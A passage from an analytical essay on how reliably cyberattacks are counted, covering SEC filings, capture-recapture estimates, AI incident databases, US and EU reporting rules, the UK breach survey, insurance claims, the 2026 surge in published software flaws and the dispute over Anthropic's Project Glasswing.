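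The health-care data gave similar results on a smaller scale. Listed companies reported 15 breaches to the health department, and six of these also appeared in SEC filings. Only three were in Hackmageddon, and seven were in neither. Companies that told one regulator but not the other did so mostly because the rules differ. Health-care law requires disclosure of patient data breaches whether or not investors would care.

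Filings are also hard to search for attacks. The researchers found 7,809 companies whose annual reports mentioned "cyber", but nearly all discussed the risk in general terms rather than an attack. Much of this text is lawyer-approved boilerplate that companies repeat every year, according to earlier research reviewed in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025). A rise in companies mentioning cyberattacks could therefore mean only that lawyers have become more careful.

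SEC rules also cover few victims. A Temple University database held 946 ransomware incidents from 2018 to 2021. After Adams and Moore removed duplicates, nonprofits, private companies and foreign firms, 61 US public companies remained. Most of the excluded victims do not file annual reports with the SEC, so stricter enforcement would not make them disclose attacks there.

### Estimating the attacks in neither record

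When two incomplete records overlap, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose a biologist marks 100 fish from a lake and puts them back. A week later she catches 50, and 10 of them have marks. One in five of the second catch is marked, so the lake should hold about 500 fish.

Hajizada and Moore's random sample of 1,300 companies has the numbers needed for this method, though they did not use it. The companies' annual reports disclosed 20 attacks. Hackmageddon listed 11, five of which were also in the annual reports.

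| | In the news | Not in the news |
|---|---|---|
| In annual reports | 5 | 15 |
| Not in annual reports | 6 | Unknown |

The annual reports caught five of the 11 attacks in the news, or 45%. If they caught the same share of all attacks, their 20 are 45% of the total:

20 × 11 / 5 = 44

The two sources together contain 26 different attacks, so about 18 of the estimated 44 are in neither. Over six years, 44 attacks on 1,300 companies is about one attack a year for every 177 companies. Few sources on cyberattacks offer a base rate with a known denominator, but this one covers only attacks serious enough for a company or a journalist to mention.

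With such small numbers, chance strongly affects the estimate. It would have been 55 if the overlap had been four attacks and 37 if it had been six. Hajizada and Moore also give two figures for the number of attacks in the sampled reports, 18 in their description of the data and 20 in their results. The correct figure is probably 20, because their table of attack types adds up to 20 and they used 20 to project that about 120 attacks appeared in all the companies' reports. With 18 and the same overlap, the estimate would be about 40.

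The method assumes that the records are independent, meaning that an attack in the news is as likely as any other to appear in an annual report. That is probably false, because a shutdown visible to customers attracts journalists and is hard to leave out of an annual report. A company may also disclose an attack only because the press already has the story. Both effects increase the overlap between the records, so the estimate comes out too low.

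The error can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 conspicuous attacks, of which each source records 80%, and 50 quiet ones, of which each records 10%. Each source then has 45 attacks, and about 32.5 are in both. The two sources together contain 57 or 58 different attacks, and the formula estimates a total of 62, when the true number is 100.

Hajizada and Moore's data contain signs of this pattern. Ransomware is hard to hide because it stops systems from working, and 59% of the ransomware attacks in their combined dataset were in both the filings and the news. Of 13 intrusions that were neither ransomware nor data breaches, 11 were in only one source. These differences between attack types suggest that 44 is an underestimate.

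The estimate can also come out too high. If an annual report describes an attack so vaguely that a researcher cannot match it to a news story, the overlap looks smaller than it is. The method can't account for attacks that the victim never noticed, because these could not appear in either record.

### Databases of AI incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the databases that collect news stories about harm involving AI. It has an entry for the exploit that Google reported in May 2026 and believed criminals had built with AI. The entry, titled *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt*, classifies the case as an "AI Incident". It lists the types of harm as economic or property harm and harm to human or fundamental rights, although the exploit has no known victims.

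An AI system wrote the explanation for the label, which is that the use of AI "directly led to a harmful event (attempted cyberattack)" that only intervention averted. The monitor's "hazard" label, which the OECD created for events that could plausibly lead to harm, seems a better fit. Verizon would not count such a case at all. The entry also presents the prevention as certain, while Google said only that it may have prevented the exploit's use.

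This labelling can make defensive successes look like evidence of growing danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out ten successful AI-assisted attacks in one year and vendors publicise two that they stopped. If the monitor labels all of them incidents, it counts 12. The next year there are eight successful attacks and vendors publicise ten that they stopped, so the monitor counts 18. Its total has risen by half, although successful attacks fell by a fifth.

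One entry does not show how often the monitor makes this choice, and an analyst could correct for it by reading the entries. The monitor also groups articles about the same event under one entry, so a widely covered attack isn't counted many times. But careful labelling would not recover attacks that the press never reported.

### What US law requires

Since January 2024, US-listed companies have had to report serious cyberattacks to the SEC without waiting for the annual report. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* that a company has four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company files the report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K.

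Few companies have used it. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts 54 such reports from 36 companies by 12 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) called the first year's total far smaller than one might have expected given the growing threat. Nearly 8,000 companies mentioned cyber risks in Hajizada and Moore's data, so well under 1% of listed companies reported a material attack in almost two years. Most attacks may not be material, but each company judges that for itself, and the four days it has to report begin only once it decides an attack is material.

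Many of the early reports also seem to have been filed as a precaution. Of 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05, only nine ever said that the attack had a material impact, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). In May 2024 the SEC clarified that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents, and companies began to report other attacks under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading. Debevoise counted six companies that reported attacks there in 2024 before the clarification and 28 afterwards. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 26 companies had reported under the voluntary heading since April 2024 and 15 under the mandatory one.

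Reports under Item 8.01 rose sharply in the second half of 2024, largely because of a clarification about how to file, so counting them alone could make the increase look like a surge in attacks. Counting reports under both headings avoids that mistake, but the total still depends on how many companies report voluntarily.

The rule may not last. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that banking groups want the SEC to drop it and Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information confidentially. SEC chair Paul Atkins has separately opened a review of Regulation S-K, which governs much of what companies put in their annual reports. In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he said he wanted to avoid requiring companies to disclose immaterial information. If the SEC narrowed its cybersecurity requirements, companies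 would report fewer attacks even if attackers were no less active.

Banks must also report serious breaches to their own regulators within 36 hours, according to Pape's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). Federal contractors that handle sensitive government information will soon have 72 hours to report breaches under rules that were close to final in October 2026 (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, 2026).

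The broadest US requirement is still pending. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and transport to tell CISA about substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and about ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then missed the September 2026 target reported in SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and everyone else does so voluntarily.

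CIRCIA could eventually give forecasters the best US record of attacks on important companies, because the law will define who must report, which would give them something like a denominator. The first years of data will be hard to interpret, because the duty to report will itself raise the number of reported attacks. Companies' lawyers will also need time to settle what counts as a substantial incident, as they did with "material" under the SEC's disclosure rules.

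On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that describes attacks using terms from MITRE's catalog, which Anthropic also used. The shared terms should make CISA's reports easier to compare with other sources but harder to compare with its own earlier reports. Outsiders may not see the details, because the government can withhold from the public what companies submit voluntarily.

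### What EU law requires

The EU has had broad mandatory reporting for longer. Since 2018, its data protection law, the GDPR, has required organisations to report most personal data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering them. The NIS2 directive of 2022 covers attacks that disrupt services as well as attacks that expose data. It applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and to some smaller ones. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Member states had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law, and many were late, so the early totals partly reflect which countries had started collecting reports.

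In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify regulators under the GDPR only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and giving them 96 hours to do so. This change would reduce notifications even if the number of breaches stayed the same, so a forecaster would have to treat the counts before and after it as separate series.

NIS2 also has a legal category, "near misses", for events that could have caused harm but were stopped or never developed. Reporting them is voluntary, and national authorities include them in the anonymised summaries they send to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months. These reports are an improvement on vendors' announcements because they go to a public authority and aren't written as marketing. But organisations can still choose which near misses to report, as vendors choose which successes to announce.

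## Surveys and insurance claims

Complaint centres and breach compilations collect the cases that reach them. A random survey draws from a list of businesses, and an insurer has a list of its policyholders, so both can report what share of a known number of organisations had an attack or a loss. That share is close to the base rate forecasters want. But survey respondents can report only the attacks they noticed, and insurers learn only of the losses that policyholders claim.

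### The UK survey

The UK government has run a survey of this kind every year since 2016. The latest, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Between August and December 2025, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by phone. It drew the businesses at random from a commercial database, called each one at least seven times unless it got a result sooner, and asked for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. It deliberately interviewed a disproportionate number of larger firms, then weighted the answers to match the UK's businesses, 81% of which have fewer than ten employees.

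Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried took part. Adjusted for ineligible firms and unusable phone numbers, the response rate was 13%, compared with 27% in the last round before the pandemic. Low participation could skew the results if victims are more or less willing to talk than other firms. A survey result of 43% would mean that 27% of firms were victims if victims were twice as willing to take part, and 60% if they were half as willing. DSIT suspects that firms with serious incidents are less willing, though it has no direct evidence.

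DSIT's survey found that 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The business figure was also 43% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. Only these three rounds are comparable, because DSIT changed the question substantially in the 2023/2024 round. The margin of error is up to 2.6 percentage points, so a change of less than about four points between two rounds could be chance.

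This 43% covers much more than breaches in Verizon's sense. Ipsos asks about incidents "even if they ended up having no impact on you", so a phishing email counts even if nobody opened it. Of the affected businesses, 51% reported only phishing. DSIT also estimates how many businesses were victims of cyber crime, a narrower category that excludes attacks that software stopped. That figure fell from 22% to 20% to 19%. Without phishing it was only 3%. Ransomware attacks, including failed ones, affected 1% of businesses, down from 3% in each of the two previous rounds, but in a sample this size the drop depends on a few dozen firms.

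Better defenses could raise or lower the 43%. A firm whose AI filter deletes every phishing email before anyone sees it may truthfully answer that it had no attacks, while a firm that installs AI monitoring may discover attacks it used to miss and answer yes for the first time.

DSIT asked about AI for the first time in this round. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks. Neither question covers AI as a defense. Ipsos tested another question, labelled AIDEFENCE, but dropped it because the data would have been of limited use and the questionnaire was already long. In 44 longer interviews, most organisations said they did not use AI for cyber defense. Most also knew of no attempted attacks using AI, though they assumed criminals were using it for things like phishing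 emails.

### One answer worth billions

A single mistaken answer about money can dominate a survey's result, while a mistaken answer to a yes-or-no question barely changes it. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that the cybercrime loss estimates of the time came largely from scaling up a handful of people's answers to a whole population. The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. The averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, and most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers. Surveys of cyber losses have no second group to check the answers against.

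The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft reached almost 5,000 people. The commission threw out two answers, one of them a claimed loss of $999,999 through "theft of intellectual property". Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion.

Suppose a survey uses 1,000 firms to represent a million, so each pound reported adds £1,000 to the national estimate. Of those firms, 980 lost nothing, 19 lost £2,000 each, and one lost £50,000, which the interviewer records as £500,000 by mistake.

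| What the survey records for the last firm | Total in the sample | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (someone deletes the answer) | £38,000 | £38 million |
| £50,000 (the true loss) | £88,000 | £88 million |
| £500,000 (the typing error) | £538,000 | £538 million |

The error adds £450,000 to the sample. If the other 19 firms all forgot their losses, that would remove only £38,000. Florêncio and Herley say that such errors push estimates up because nobody can report a loss below zero, but there is no limit on how much someone can exaggerate. The problem is worse when victims are rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up losses, half of the reported losses could be false, and a larger sample would not help.

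A large loss makes the estimate unstable even when it is reported truthfully. If next year's sample contains no firm with a large loss, the national estimate falls from £88 million to about £40 million, and a vendor could easily credit its AI for the drop. Because a few victims suffer most of the real losses, a small survey will usually miss the worst cases and underestimate the total, but will occasionally include one and greatly overestimate it. Florêncio and Herley describe an upward bias from false answers, but missing the largest true losses can outweigh it.

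Missing responses can distort a survey's loss estimate as much as wrong answers can. Using a survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, NIST estimated that manufacturers lost between $8.3 billion and $36.3 billion to cybercrime. It got the low figure by assuming that firms that did not respond lost nothing, and the high figure by assuming that they lost as much on average as firms that responded.

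DSIT has adopted some of the obvious precautions. It no longer publishes average costs, and it advises against using its survey to calculate a national total. Instead it gives the median cost of a firm's most disruptive attack (£0) and the 95th percentile (£4,000). Interviewers read unusually high or low figures back to respondents. Researchers then listened to the recordings of five suspicious answers. They changed one to "don't know" and raised several figures from a large business whose losses had exceeded the questionnaire's maximum amounts. Automatically deleting extreme answers would have removed a real and very costly attack.

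DSIT still uses the mean to estimate the number of cyber crimes. Business victims reported a median of three crimes in the past year but a mean of 19, and DSIT scales that mean up to an estimate of 5.19 million crimes nationwide. Florêncio and Herley treat a mean about four times the median as a sign that a survey needs an extra sample of the most affected people, and here it is more than six times the median. DSIT also raised the highest answer allowed on several questions about numbers of attacks from 999 to 9,999. Each respondent represents about 670 businesses on average, so one that answered 9,999 could add 6.7 million crimes, more than the published total.

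### What insurers count

Insurers avoid some of these problems because they check losses before paying claims and know exactly how many policies they sold. In 2010 a vice president of the insurer Chubb said the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data", as Florêncio and Herley reported. Chubb now publishes the number of claims per 100 policies and the average cost of a claim. The table below shows the US figures from Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), and its last column multiplies the number of claims per 100 policies by the average cost.

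| Yearly revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 → 2025 | Average claim, 2024 → 2025 | Cost per 100 policies, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1.21 → 1.39 | $215,000 → $142,000 | $0.26 million → $0.20 million |
| $100 million to $999 million | 6.02 → 5.22 | $619,000 → $759,000 | $3.7 million → $4.0 million |
| $1 billion or more | 15.16 → 9.95 | $2.2 million → $4.4 million | $33.6 million → $44.1 million |

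Large companies made a third fewer claims, but their claims cost almost a third more in total. Their claim rate was 8.91 in 2022 and 9.40 in 2023, so the fall in 2025 looks like a return to normal after a bad year.

Other firms' figures show different trends. The insurer Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Its claim rate rose by 3% in 2025 to 1.54%, and its average claim fell by 19% to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Lerner (2026), in *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025*, reported that the insurance broker Marsh received 29% fewer claim notifications from its US and Canadian clients. The headline refers to frequency, but the article describes a fall in the number of notifications, which could also mean that Marsh had fewer clients.

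Insurance claims are a small and unusual subset of attacks. Chubb's smallest policyholders in Europe and the UK made 1.58 claims per 100 policies in 2025, while 43 in every 100 UK businesses told Ipsos they had noticed a breach or attack. Some claims involve no attacker. In one of Chubb's US examples, a company paid $6.5 million to settle thousands of privacy complaints about tracking software on its website. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) carries the headline "Average claims cost fell 19% as attacks increased", although the increase was a 3% rise in claims, not attacks.

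Policyholders also differ from other businesses. In the UK survey, 32% of large businesses but only 8% of those with fewer than ten employees had a dedicated cyber policy, and 22% of all businesses did not know whether they had any cover. Insurers then choose among applicants. One charity told Ipsos that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate. Insured firms may therefore be safer than average, though firms that expect trouble also have more reason to buy insurance.

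Chubb's large US customers made more than 20 claims per 100 policies in both 2020 and 2021, and about nine in 2022. Chubb attributes the drop to its clients' better security, but the rate would also have fallen if Chubb had stopped insuring its riskiest applicants.

Changes in policy terms can produce a trend in claims even if attacks stay the same. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Suppose that ten insured firms suffer losses in a year, six of $5,000 and four of $50,000. With a deductible of $2,500, all ten claim, and the average payout is $20,500. If the insurer raises the deductible to $10,000, only four firms can claim, and the average payout is $40,000. The number of claims has fallen by 60% and their average cost has almost doubled, though the attacks were identical. Chubb's figures for larger US companies also show fewer claims and a higher average cost.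 Chubb attributes the higher costs to business interruption and lawsuits, which may well be right, but an outsider would need to know the deductibles to rule out a change in them as the cause.

Insurers can also change terms in ways that bring in more claims. According to Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*, Coalition began offering lower deductibles to customers who report a fraudulent transfer within 72 hours. That should help recover money and also raise the number of small frauds reported to Coalition.

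### Do claims show that AI defenses work?

Chubb says that AI-driven detection and better resilience steadied the frequency of incidents in several markets in 2025. It breaks down its claim rates by company size and region, so readers cannot use them to compare policyholders that have AI defenses with those that don't.

The differences by company size partly fit Chubb's explanation. In Europe and the UK, claims per policy fell for medium-sized and large companies and rose by 86% for small ones. The US had the same split, with a rise of 15% for small companies. DSIT found that 45% of large businesses use AI tools of some kind, compared with 21% of all businesses. But large businesses are also more likely to have almost every other protection. For example, 90% of them require two-factor authentication, compared with 47% of all businesses. The gap in claims could come from any of these measures,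 or from criminals turning to easier targets.

Some insurers are also vendors. Coalition sends its customers security alerts and sells a combination of insurance and protection that it calls Active Insurance. Its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that businesses are twice as likely to have a cyber incident as they were five years ago and that more security tools are not making them safer, but it gives no source for the doubling. Coalition's own claim rate fell by 7% in 2024 and rose by 3% in 2025, which leaves it about 4% lower over two years. Its customers may be better protected than other firms, but a reader cannot tell from a sales page how much of the difference comes from its product. An insurer has a strong reason to get its internal estimates right, because it loses money when they are too low, but this pressure applies less to what it publishes.

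### Why better-protected firms can report more attacks

In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses also have far more security, so anyone who compared firms with and without a given protection could conclude that it attracts attackers. Size is a confounder because it affects both a firm's protection and the number of attacks it suffers.

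The effect can hide a highly effective defense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool halves every firm's chance of a breach, and that large firms are more likely to buy it and five times as likely to suffer a breach.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 2 breaches among 100 firms (2%) | 36 among 900 (4%) |
| Large firms | 80 among 800 (10%) | 40 among 200 (20%) |
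| All firms | 82 among 900 (9.1%) | 76 among 1,100 (6.9%) |

Firms with the tool have more breaches overall, even though the tool halved the risk in both groups. If firms without it also notice only half of their breaches, they will report 38 breaches, a rate of 3.5%. The tool will then seem to have multiplied the risk by 2.6.

Comparing firms of similar size removes the first distortion but not the second. A firm may also have strong security because attackers got in last year, since 61% of UK businesses that had a breach or attack took some action to prevent another. When a survey asks about defenses and attacks in the same interview, researchers cannot easily tell which came first.

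Researchers studying real companies have struggled with these problems. Adams and Moore cite a 2021 review of cyber risk measurement by Woods and Böhme, who describe managing such risk as "more of an art than a science". These studies often rely on publicly reported incidents, which over-represent large organisations, so researchers are most likely to see attacks on the firms with the most security.

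Adams and Moore also cite a 2023 study by Gandal and colleagues, who used survey data from Israeli companies and found that those with more security controls were significantly less likely to suffer an incident. Larger size and better detection would both tend to make companies with more controls report more incidents, so the finding is stronger evidence for security controls than a raw comparison would suggest. Careful management could still explain part of it, because a company that installs more controls may also train its staff better and choose its suppliers more carefully. The finding does not show whether AI tools would add to the protection these companies already have.

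## Software flaws found, fixed and exploited

A company that sells AI can show that its model finds software flaws, because anyone can check a flaw once the details are public. But finding a flaw lowers aggregate risk only if someone reports it, the maker fixes it, the people who run the software install the fix, and an attacker would otherwise have used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company truthfully announces that its model has found 10,000 flaws. The company reports half of them, makers fix 40% of those, and half of the affected machines get the fix in time. If attackers would have used one in twenty of the 2,000 fixed flaws, the project has prevented half of the harm from 100 flaws.

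### Twice as many flaws in 2026

The public catalog of software flaws has grown much faster in 2026 than in 2025. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November 2026, as Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Growth also sped up during the year. Google counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026). The tracking site Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months, so the following ten and a half weeks must have added roughly 40,000, or about 16,000 a month. At mid-year, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecast around 66,000 for all of 2026, according to Trend Micro (2026). The total probably passed that in September.

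Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people searching for flaws with AI. This is his judgement, since finders often don't say what tools they used. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified only 1,061 flaws as found with AI, about 3% of the roughly 35,000 published in the first half of 2026.

Some of the growth has other causes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that organisations that assign numbers to flaws have been clearing backlogs, and that more projects now publish advisories through GitHub. More organisations may also be issuing numbers. According to jericho.blog (2026), the developers of the Linux kernel, the third-largest source of entries in 2025, number bugs that may not be security flaws, on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug". Trend Micro reports that the share of flaws rated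 critical has roughly halved as the total has grown, so the number of critical flaws may hardly have changed.

### What the 1.4% covers

VulnCheck says that the exploited share has held steady at about 1.4%, which comes to 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a constant share would mean twice as many exploited flaws. The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, so exploited flaws have grown more slowly than the total, but they have still increased. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 for all of 2025, and the 2026 figure was already 54% higher with almost seven weeks of the year left.

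VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws first shown to be exploited in the period, whatever their age, by the number published in the period, so it also isn't the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. Of the 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 148 had been public for more than a year, according to the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). For 2025, counting only flaws published that year gives a lower figure of 422, or about 1%, according to a news article that Miravi reposted as *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. That figure will rise as attackers exploit more of those flaws.

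Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because wider access to numbering raised the second without affecting the first. If organisations doubled the number of published flaws next year by filing harmless bugs, the exploited share would halve even if attackers' behaviour did not change. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to risk than the share, and several organisations publish that count.

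| Count | Earlier period | Latest period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November 2026 | Up 103% |
| First evidence of exploitation, flaws of any age (VulnCheck) | 884 in 2025 | 1,363 by 13 November 2026 | Up 54% |
| Published and exploited in the same period (Google) | 127 in 2025 | 141 in January–August 2026 | Up 11% in two-thirds of the time |
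| Additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws (Cisco Talos) | A year earlier | To October 2026 | Up 37% |

All of these depend on someone noticing the attacks, but they all show that exploited flaws have increased by much less than published ones. VulnCheck's figure needs some caution because it went from 495 in the first six months to 868 in the next four and a half, while Zero Day Clock, which merges several catalogs including VulnCheck's, had only 674 by the end of August. Attacks may have surged in the autumn, or VulnCheck may have started collecting reports from more places.

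Microsoft's monthly releases show the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them most clearly. They averaged about 100 fixes before June, according to Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Hinton reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) that the September release had 975 fixes, three of them for flaws already under attack, and that October's had 1,415, with one under attack. These counts include only attacks known on the day the fix came out, so they miss attacks by people who studied the fix afterwards. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

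There is no clear evidence that flaws found by AI are exploited less often than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, 14 had been exploited, or 1.3%, slightly more than the 1% for all flaws published in 2025. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that fixes arrived in time or that attackers never wanted the flaws.

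### The dispute over Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. It publishes its progress on a dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

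| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, Patrick Garrity's critical review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. In the two months before the review, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

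Both counts of fixed flaws, 217 and 629, are correct. As Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of fixes, and it has been growing. On 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard totals preserved by the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November, the number of reported flaws had more than tripled, and maintainers had fixed 12% of them.

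Garrity also emphasized the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two in September to almost 1,700 in November. He took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is almost no evidence about other people's discoveries. The duplicates do mean that there are fewer distinct flaws than the 37,966 candidates listed, and Anthropic lowered three of its published totals for this reason.

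Garrity's criticism of the findings' quality is better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate covers only the sixth of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. VulnCheck also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

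Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, find and quietly fix in their own products, and these fixes might be the larger part of the benefit. The counts also don't measure whether users install the patches, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be in wide use. Both organisations also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck ends its review with an advertisement for its own data and Anthropic sells the model.

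The two agree that the process gets stuck at human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service lets projects receive unreviewed reports, which arrive sooner but leave the checking to maintainers. Some maintainers are already rationing their attention. Since 26 October, curl has accepted private reports only for serious flaws and has asked people to post minor ones publicly, where more volunteers can help.

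AI could speed up the fixes as well, but it may not be reliable enough to do so unsupervised. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws under varied instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't break anything else, and both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, and a dashboard would probably have counted those flaws as fixed. Six flaws is a small sample, and both models are now well behind the best available, so the failure rate today could be much lower.

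### Installing the fix before attackers arrive

Organisations have to install a fix once it exists, and they were already falling behind in 2025. Verizon found that the share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% that year, while the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. An organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 39. This comparison is rough, because the shares and the median may describe different organisations, but it suggests that security teams were fixing flaws about as fast as before but had more to fix.

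If an organization's capacity to patch is more or less fixed, many minor fixes could delay an urgent one. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines and programs remained unpatched, even though it looked only at flaws with known attacks. Tenable supplied Verizon with patching data and also sells software for managing patches.

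CISA responded to the growing list in June 2026 with a directive that sets federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws by risk. An agency must establish whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control the flaw would give them. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check for signs of a break-in.

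Attackers appear to be getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, though the full breakdown is less alarming.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
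| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

In both periods, attackers had used 38% or 39% of these flaws within a month of publication. The median fell largely because old flaws made up less of the total, which would happen in a year when the number of new flaws grew rapidly even if attackers were no faster. For example, if attackers normally exploit ten of each year's new flaws immediately and another ten two years later, then in a year when the number of new flaws doubles, they would exploit 20 new flaws and ten old ones, and the typical exploited flaw would be younger.

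Other measures do point to faster attacks, at least on some flaws. CrowdStrike, a security firm, found that 88% of attacks on flaws with a public demonstration exploit began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release, according to an article in The Register that Cornelißen cites. That figure leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacked. Rapid7 (2026), another vendor, counted 146 newly published high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

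Google's analysts think attackers are mostly exploiting flaws that already have fixes. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, told reporters that criminals may be using language models to compare a program's old and new versions, work out what the fix changed, and attack machines that lack it. If so, every fix also helps attackers until everyone has installed it.

### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

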